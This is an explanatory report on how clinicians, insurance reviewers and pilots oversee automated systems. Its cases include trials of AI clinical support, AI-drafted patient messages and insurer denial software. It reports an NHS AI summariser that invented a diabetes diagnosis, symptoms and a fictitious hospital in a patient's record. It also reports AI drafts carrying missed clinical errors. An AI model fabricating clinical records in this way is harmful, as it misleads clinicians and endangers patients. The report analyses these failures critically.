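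Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time. A label, supposedly from an AI system, described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In fact, the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either in the second. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

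| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

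In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. They gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other. The labels would have seemed correct to someone with only a rough impression of who recovered. To find the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate.

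That explanation does not work for the second experiment, in which 70% of both groups recovered whatever the physicians did. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover. The physicians still rated the useless drug as moderately effective, and more effective for patients with the favourable label.

Physicians who viewed AI more favourably, or thought this system more reliable, did not follow the labels significantly more than others did. The problem may have little to do with AI, because Vinas and her co-authors had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public when the labels were not attributed to AI.

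They also acknowledge a more charitable explanation. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease or its treatment, or whether the system had been validated. In a clinic, doctors could check a label against the patient's history and their own medical knowledge. But they would rarely get an immediate, unambiguous result for every patient, which makes errors harder to learn from.

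### A trial in Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan trial put a language model into ordinary primary care at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. An officer types her notes as usual, and a tool called AI Consult automatically shows her GPT-4o's comments, marked green if the model found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The software checks her work first, and she then has to judge whether its objection is right.

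One officer, Njeri, told reporters that she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited AI Consult with helping her. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The officers treated 9,691 patients who enrolled between April and July 2025, and a panel of six family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34).

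These results probably reflect better decisions to some extent, but the panel rated the officers' notes, and the system let officers copy the model's suggestions into them. A better note therefore doesn't always show that the officer reasoned better.

Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. It affected 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

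The raw failure rate was slightly lower without AI, but adjusting for the clinic and the officer reversed the direction of the difference. The researchers had randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimate that AI led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

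The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it could not reliably detect a smaller effect. Penda Health already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so there may have been fewer errors for the tool to correct than there would be elsewhere. Two of the researchers hold stock options in the company. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

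### When clinicians reject good advice

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, in which the software flagged a clinician's work as wrong. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42, and was neutral on the other 40. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

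Officers rejected the advice outright in 232 of the 1,000 cases. At least 150 of those rejections were false challenges, even if they included every neutral or unsafe piece of advice. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases, so many of the unjustified responses must have been cases in which officers followed the advice at least partly.

The physicians in Lahore accepted too much bad advice, while these officers rejected a lot of advice that experts thought sound. The order of work may explain part of the difference. An officer who has already examined the patient and typed a diagnosis must change her own decision to follow a red alert, while a physician who gets a recommendation with a new case has not yet made a decision. The officers may also have known things about their patients that they had not typed. They were also seeing patients in person, in visits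 that typically lasted 11 minutes.

Neither result supports simply telling clinicians to trust AI less. If the Kenyan officers had been even more sceptical, they might have avoided some of the 42 unsafe suggestions, but they would have rejected more of the 918 good ones. The tool's benefit depended on the officers knowing which alerts to follow, and they often chose differently from the panel.

### Editing drafted messages

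Over 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians reply to messages that patients send through online portals. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 practising primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

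For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 65% of the 20 doctors missed the error, so at least 52 of the 80 replies went out with the error still in them. Only one doctor caught all four errors, and only five caught the missed ketoacidosis.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 doctors missed each error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four doctors per draft edited it without correcting the error. A hospital that counts edits as a sign of careful review would therefore count some of these missed errors as careful reviews, since a doctor can improve the tone of a message about a child's stomach bug without checking the diagnosis.

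Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that vigilance fell because most drafts were fine. Even so, four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and doctors might do worse if they met one only every few hundred messages. But the patients were imaginary, and doctors may take more care when a real child could be harmed. Because the doctors only reviewed AI drafts, the exercise also can't show how many of the same problems they would have missed if they had written the replies themselves.

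Carefully checking AI-drafted replies to patients takes up some of the time the drafts are meant to save. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care doctors at a large rural health system, comparing AI-generated replies with real ones, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and that editing them could add to doctors' work. If a health system schedules its doctors on the assumption that the drafts save time, the doctors have less time to find what is missing.

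### The false diabetes diagnosis in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to a routine diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the invitation to a summary in his medical record labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie, made by Anima Health, summarises incoming documents for general practices and suggests codes for the record.

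The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time the entry appeared. The summary left out the tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, which he had not had, and attributed them to probable heart disease. It also listed a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and medicines with doses. The document was supposedly from "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

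Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that a human medical summariser had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was then distracted and saved the original version. Noble called it a one-off case of human error and said that a person reviews every document before the practice acts on it or files it.

If Noble's account is right, the reviewer noticed the problem, diagnosed it and decided to override the software, and failed only to put the correction into the record. More training in spotting AI errors would not have helped. Better software design might have, such as discarding the software's draft once someone began to edit it, or asking for confirmation before saving a version without the edits.

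The invented hospital would have made this summary unusually easy to doubt. A busy reviewer would have much less reason to open the original letter if a summary gave a plausible false diagnosis under a real hospital's name. An NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

The summary became part of the man's medical history. The screening invitation was presumably based on it, and whoever sent the letter had no obvious reason to doubt it. The day after the letter arrived, the man went for a blood test he had already booked, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. The nurse asked him whether he had diabetes, which the summariser, working from documents, could not easily do. He said no, and they went through his notes together and found the AI-generated summaries.

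Annie was registered in the UK as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category, which also covers bandages and examination lights. Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of AI tools in this category before it enters a patient's record, so the low classification depends on the check that failed here. At the time, Anima Health was seeking registration in Class 2a, which has stricter controls.

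The error came to light because it produced a letter that puzzled the patient. If the summary had left out a real diagnosis, he might have received no letter, and no nurse would have seen an entry to question. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, has warned that patients are often the ones who notice errors in AI-written notes, The Next Web reports. The NHS employee who spoke to Nolan pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might never know there was a problem.

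## Insurance doctors approving automated denials of care

The reviewer in the London case had the hospital's letter and was free to correct the summary. Doctors who sign refusals for American health insurers may have neither advantage. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records and use her own judgement. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each such refusal they signed.

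### The path of a claim

A nurse usually screens an insurance claim first. A medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims, then decides whether the care was medically necessary. If the director denies the claim, the patient receives a letter with the director's signature. The patient can appeal to another doctor at the company and then, under some plans, to an independent reviewer.

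Insurers use software in different ways when deciding whether to pay for care. Cigna's program compares the code for a test with the code for the patient's diagnosis and flags mismatches. This usually happens after the test, so a patient whose claim is refused is left with a bill. The program in the UnitedHealth litigation predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. If the insurer stops paying while the patient is still in a nursing facility, he has to leave or pay for the stay himself while he appeals.

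### Cigna's PxDx

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, joined Cigna in 2010 to find savings. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it easier to just pay for cheaper tests. Muney's team listed the tests and procedures Cigna would accept for particular illnesses, and the company later named the list PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software turned down claims that did not match the list, and medical directors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 took only ten seconds.

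In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way, spending 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director refused 121,000 of them. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, the full working time of some 30 doctors over those two months, so she could not have reviewed them properly however well trained or conscientious she was.

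In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its list for automated denials, and it went on to add it. Its officials estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the change would save money only if doctors did not do the usual review.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that ProPublica was wrong to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. According to the company, PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and because the review happens after treatment, nobody is denied care. Cigna has also said that PxDx is simple code matching, not AI. That fits Muney's account of a system that compares claims with a list, but the complaint that doctors did not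 examine the claims applies whether or not the system uses AI.

Muney said the list identified claims Cigna already had a right to refuse, in which case opening the file would add nothing. But a pair of codes can leave out the reason for a test. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though documenting one would normally require a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

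Some Cigna executives had doubts about whether such fast refusals were legal. A former official who helped conceive the program said they sent the idea to the legal department, which approved it. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

Cigna members have since sued in California, where insurers must give claims a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, as The Hospitalist reports. On 30 October 2026 they asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). That request does not establish that PxDx was unlawful.

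### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The PxDx doctors lacked time and information. In the case against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs say that staff also lacked the authority to depart from the software.

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the federal insurance programme for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient should need care. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a commentary critical of the company. His estate and other families allege that UnitedHealth used nH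 Predict in place of doctors.

HEALTH CARE un-covered also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. For a 19-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a group's average, an employee could give one patient extra days only by shortening another's stay. No court has decided whether the company ran such a policy or how it affected any patient.

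UnitedHealth denies the central claim, that nH Predict made adverse decisions in place of physicians. In *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), its lawyers call the allegation false. They have also told the court that the tool does not make coverage decisions, and that the plaintiffs therefore start from a "faulty premise". The magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, left that question for later.

In February 2025 the trial judge, John Tunheim, dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the families can argue that it broke a promise.

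Elkins then ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evidence about how much freedom its staff had. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The company must also produce records of performance reviews, pay and discipline for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data.

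In the same order, Elkins cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing supports the plaintiffs, but it cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of handing claims to a new contractor.

The case is still far from trial. By August 2026 neither side had questioned any fact witnesses under oath. On 1 September Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She also asked both sides to propose extensions to other deadlines. Elkins's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class status and set the case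 to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

According to the law firm AGG, the complaint says UnitedHealth knew that nH Predict had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. If patients appeal two denials in every thousand, their appeals provide no direct evidence about the other 998.

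Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed denials that were also wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a wrong denial and every failed one confirms a right denial, then:

error rate of all denials = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Appeals show a and r but not u, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The table shows the resulting range for the plaintiffs' figures and two wider sets of data. The 2023 figures for all Medicare Advantage requests for advance approval come from HEALTH CARE un-covered. The June 2024 nursing facility figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

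| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible error rate of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to almost 100% |
| All Medicare Advantage advance approvals, 2023 | about 12% | over 80% | about 10% to 98% |
| Admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the share of wrongful denials lower among unchallenged denials than among appealed ones. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, however strong their cases are. Independent doctors could estimate how many unchallenged denials were wrong by reviewing a random sample of them. Social media platforms' appeal figures also leave out decisions that nobody challenged.

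Even r is an imperfect measure, because an insurer may reverse a denial when new paperwork arrives or when conceding costs less than arguing. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing facility denials, so it may be conceding to almost anyone who appeals. The American Hospital Association reports lower reversal rates for long-term hospital care (36%) and inpatient rehabilitation (43%). The inspector general concluded from the 95% reversal rate for nursing facilities that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care.

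NaviHealth reviewed half of the nursing facility requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. That raises doubts about naviHealth's first reviews, but it is weak evidence about nH Predict, because these were requests for admission and the lawsuit concerns a tool that predicts length of stay.

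### Rules that require a real decision

Laws requiring a doctor's review did not prevent batch signing at Cigna, so newer rules specify what the reviewer must do. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Signing 50 refusals in ten seconds would plainly break that rule. A director who glances at a summary before agreeing with the software is harder to catch, because the law sets no minimum review time. A regulator could ask for records of which files the director opened and for how long. Insurers may well have these records, since the 1.2-second average review time came from Cigna's own documents.

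California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An insurer's software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. State regulators can inspect the software, but they would still need the reviewers' activity records to find out whether anyone considered the patient's case.

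Neither law is likely to help people in Lokken's position, because federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. It overrode five of the claims in his case.

Medicare also requires human review in WISeR, a six-state pilot that began in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, including skin substitutes and nerve-stimulator implants, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to recommend against payment. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so the clinician's employer earns more when she refuses a request. Medicare can audit the decisions, but patients and outside researchers depend on what it publishes. They could not tell from counts of refusals and appeals alone how many refusals were wrong.

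The inspector general recommended that the federal agency in charge of Medicare Advantage regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the related recommendations on nursing facility denials.

### Who weighs cost against need

Insurers pay for care out of shared funds, and some tests don't help patients, so someone has to be able to refuse payment. Muney argued that everyone benefits when insurers don't pay for unneeded care. An insurer or a government can weigh costs when deciding what a plan will cover, and if it publishes the rule, members can object or choose another plan. Whether a particular patient needs the covered care is a clinical question, and the doctor who answers it should have no stake in her employer's savings.

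PxDx blurred that division. In an internal presentation, Cigna officials weighed the cost of the nerve test and acknowledged that refusals would create "a negative customer experience". The doctors who later signed refusals were not asked to weigh anything, yet letters such as the one van Terheyden received presented the result as a medical judgement.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the software without being penalized. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and anyone who opened the files would have cleared far fewer. At naviHealth, the alleged 1% target would have made disagreement grounds for discipline. Regulators could check how often each reviewer overrides the software, and what happened to the pay and performance ratings of those who did so most.

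## Air France 447 and the sudden return of control to the pilots

The autopilot on Air France flight 447 was conventional rule-based automation. On the night of the crash it switched itself off, as designed, when its airspeed readings disagreed. The two co-pilots had to take over without warning at high altitude, where they had never practised handling this situation. Within a minute the aircraft was stalling.

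The main source for what happened is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. The BEA relied largely on the flight recorders, which search teams recovered from the Atlantic floor 23 months after the crash.

### From cruise to stall

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. About eight minutes before the trouble began, the captain left the cockpit for a routine rest. A 32-year-old co-pilot with 2,936 flying hours was responsible for the controls (the pilot flying), and a 37-year-old co-pilot with 6,547 hours was checking the instruments and flight path (the monitoring pilot). They expected turbulence and turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar. Neither mentioned the risk of ice in the speed probes.

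Ice crystals blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, most likely all three. These small tubes face the oncoming air, and the pressure inside them rises with speed, so a blocked probe can give a speed reading that is far too low. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Without two consistent readings, the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too.

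An alarm alerted the pilots that the autopilot was off but did not indicate why. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, yet the screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust control. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the pilots to think that flying too fast was the main danger.

The bad readings also changed the flight-control mode, the rules computers use to convert the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. In the usual mode, normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. The computers switched to alternate law, which removes that protection and leaves only a stall warning. The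 monitoring pilot read out the change, but the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant.

The aircraft rolled to the right. The pilot flying took the controls and moved the stick almost from one side to the other to level the wings. He also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The blocked probes had made his display show a false loss of about 330 feet, so he may have been trying to return to his original altitude. If he had not pulled back, the aircraft would have stayed almost level, although it needed a little more thrust to hold its speed. Instead it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and slowed down.

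Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds". Air France's procedure for this was to switch off the remaining automatic guidance and set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which keep the aircraft safe even when nobody knows its speed. Neither pilot called for it. The monitoring pilot read out fault messages, then noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

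The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds, but by then the crew had begun to doubt their instruments. The monitoring pilot switched the right-hand display to another probe just before its original source recovered, which unintentionally prolonged the error. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

### The stall warning that stopped

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a synthetic voice began repeating "stall" and continued for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

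Besides the warning, the pilots had probably felt the aircraft shake, which on an A330 happens only near a stall. But they had no display of the angle of attack, and the marker for the stall speed had disappeared because the computers had rejected the speed readings.

The pilots also had misleading guidance. The flight director, crossbars on each pilot's display that show where to steer, had vanished and then reappeared four seconds before the stall warning, in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. If the pilot flying followed the bars despite the warning, he made a commission error. BEA thought the bars had probably influenced him, but the flight recorder did not store their position, so investigators had to reconstruct what he saw.

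The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning stopped because all three measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots in the stall. The computers discarded angle-of-attack readings in that condition because slow airflow makes them unreliable and could cause false alarms.

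When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by wrongly pulling the nose up, which silenced it. This pattern of warnings must have confused the captain, who had not seen how the trouble began, but BEA judged that it was doubtless already too late to recover the aircraft.

The co-pilots told the captain that they had lost control and tried everything. None of the three mentioned a stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with its nose still 16 degrees up, and all 228 people on board died.

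### Why the pilots lost control

Neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it included none of the fault messages they saw that night. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, in sessions where they expected the stall warning. An aircraft in cruise is much closer to its limits, and increasing the angle of attack by about 1.5 degrees is enough to trigger the warning. This fits Bainbridge's argument that automation deprives operators of the practice they need when it fails.

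Startle, the involuntary reaction to a sudden event, explains the first few seconds better than the minutes that followed. The BEA considered surprise normal for any crew at that moment and attributed the abrupt first pull on the stick largely to it. But the pilot flying kept pulling without ever telling his colleague what he was trying to do, and investigators could only list possible reasons. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or half-consciously making a climb he had wanted to make earlier.

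The best evidence that cockpit design mattered comes from other crews. BEA compared reports from 17 similar events and found that crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable speeds. Many also thought the stall warning was inconsistent with their situation. Pilots had some reason to distrust it, because in alternate law turbulence can briefly set off the warning, and this isn't dangerous as long as they keep the aircraft steady. If the crew of flight 447 heard the warning and dismissed it, they made a false challenge. But they may not have noticed it, since experiments have found that people with a heavy visual workload can miss alarms.

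The pilot flying may also have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He said he had the impression that they "have speed", and he reduced the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots learned in theory classes that excessive speed was as dangerous as a stall, and some training material associated shaking with both.

In the earlier events that Airbus and Air France knew about, crews with much the same training and warnings stayed close to their flight path, whereas flight 447 made a large, sustained climb. Neither poor design nor a lack of practice therefore explains why this flight ended so differently.

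Better coordination might have stopped that climb. The monitoring pilot noticed it, and BEA judged his instructions imprecise but sufficient for the short term. However, one pilot cannot easily see the other's sidestick movements, so he may have missed how hard his colleague was pulling. The captain had also left the less experienced co-pilot in charge, but only implicitly. After the disconnection, the monitoring pilot began to lead, and neither man acknowledged the change. When he took the controls about a minute and a half in, the pilot flying took them back almost immediately without saying so.

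The fault in the probes was known before the flight. Air France had begun replacing that model in April 2009 and modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. It finished modifying the fleet by 11 June. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had examined earlier icing events and decided not to make the change compulsory. An AP investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002, according to the agency's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

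Working probes would almost certainly have prevented the crash, because the autopilot would have stayed on. But the icing caused false speeds on the displays for about a minute at most, and the crew could have held a steady nose angle and suitable thrust until the correct speeds returned. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had relied on crews to do this without checking whether they did. They considered the risk under control because a procedure existed, and did not notice that crews repeatedly failed to use it.

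### The manslaughter case

The BEA investigates accidents to improve safety and does not assign blame. French courts considered who was to blame and disagreed about whether the companies' failings had caused the deaths.

In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It found that both had made mistakes but that nobody could prove those mistakes had caused the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped but then appealed the acquittal. The appeal trial ran for eight weeks between September and December 2025. This time prosecutors asked for convictions, according to Bir's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026).

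On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. It found that Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of the sensor problems and had not properly informed the airlines' crews, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots and inform them adequately.

The two rulings differ mainly in how they treat the pilots' role. Airbus emphasised what it called erratic behaviour by the crew. If the crew's errors were an independent cause of the crash, the companies' faults might not have been decisive. The appeal court's presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that "nothing can be held against" the pilots and that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which they acted. The appeal court did not rule out pilot error, but it considered the crew insufficiently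 prepared for an extremely complex failure.

That is more generous to the pilots than BEA's account, which lists their control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the events that led to the crash. The two are compatible because an action can help cause an accident without being blameworthy. Under the ruling, the companies' duty included preparing the pilots, and the pilots' poor flying does not excuse a failure to prepare them.

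Both companies said they would appeal the conviction, and Airbus said it would go to France's highest court, AP reports. A French pilots' union welcomed the verdict and said it would be unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible.

### Changes in training

Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session in the summer of 2009, before investigators had found the recorders. The session covered unreliable speeds during take-off and cruise, high-altitude flight in alternate law, the approach to a stall with the stall warning sounding, and landing without a speed display. In September 2009 Airbus recommended that airlines include a high-altitude session on hand-flying and unreliable speeds in their next round of recurrent training.

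From March 2010, Air France also required a captain handing over to designate the relief co-pilot, who sits on the left and monitors while the other co-pilot flies. The airline began introducing a decision-making method in which the co-pilot speaks first and the captain then decides.

BEA asked EASA to require regular exercises in hand-flying near a stall and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude. These skills are part of upset-recovery training, which teaches pilots to recognise and correct an aircraft's departure from safe flight, such as an extreme nose angle or a stall. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators had already written a guide to this training and updated it in 2008, the year before the crash. But the co-pilots' last training records and checks included no stall recovery at high altitude.

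The US Federal Aviation Administration also issued non-binding guidance on stalls. It recommended realistic simulator scenarios in which automatic systems disengage, practice in dealing with startle, and further training at each stage of a pilot's career. According to AP, the crash led to changes in pilot training and in the regulations for speed sensors.

Surprise is harder to practise than recovery. Pilots who have read the programme for a simulator session know roughly which failure is coming, and BEA found that airlines' exercises were repetitive and familiar to crews. It therefore also asked EASA to ensure that training scenarios include surprise. Airlines that do this must keep changing their scenarios, because pilots will expect a failure they have already met in the simulator.

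## The Boeing 737 MAX and automation that acted on a faulty sensor

On flight 447, the computers detected that the speed readings disagreed and returned control to the pilots. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function that relied on one sensor and made no such comparison. When that sensor read too high, the function repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. Two aircraft crashed this way within five months, killing 346 people. Like the A330's autopilot, the function was rule-based.

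### What MCAS did

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the origin of the function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the wing's angle of attack was already high. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS was originally for fairly high speeds, but Boeing later extended it to low ones.

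MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser's angle so they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the control column. They normally use electric thumb switches but can also turn a wheel by hand. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. If the sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds to lower the nose.

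Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the thumb switches. But if the sensor still read high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. A working sensor's reading would soon drop, and MCAS would then return the stabiliser to its original position. If a broken sensor kept reading high, every correction by the pilots could lead to another nose-down movement. Each movement started from wherever the pilots had left the stabiliser, so if they undid only half of each one, the nose would be trimmed further down each time.

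Pilots' manuals and training for the MAX did not mention MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which gave it a reason to keep the list of differences short. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS. As a result, the FAA, which certifies American aircraft, left MCAS out of a key document on pilot training. Only one of the two pilots stood trial, and a jury later acquitted him.

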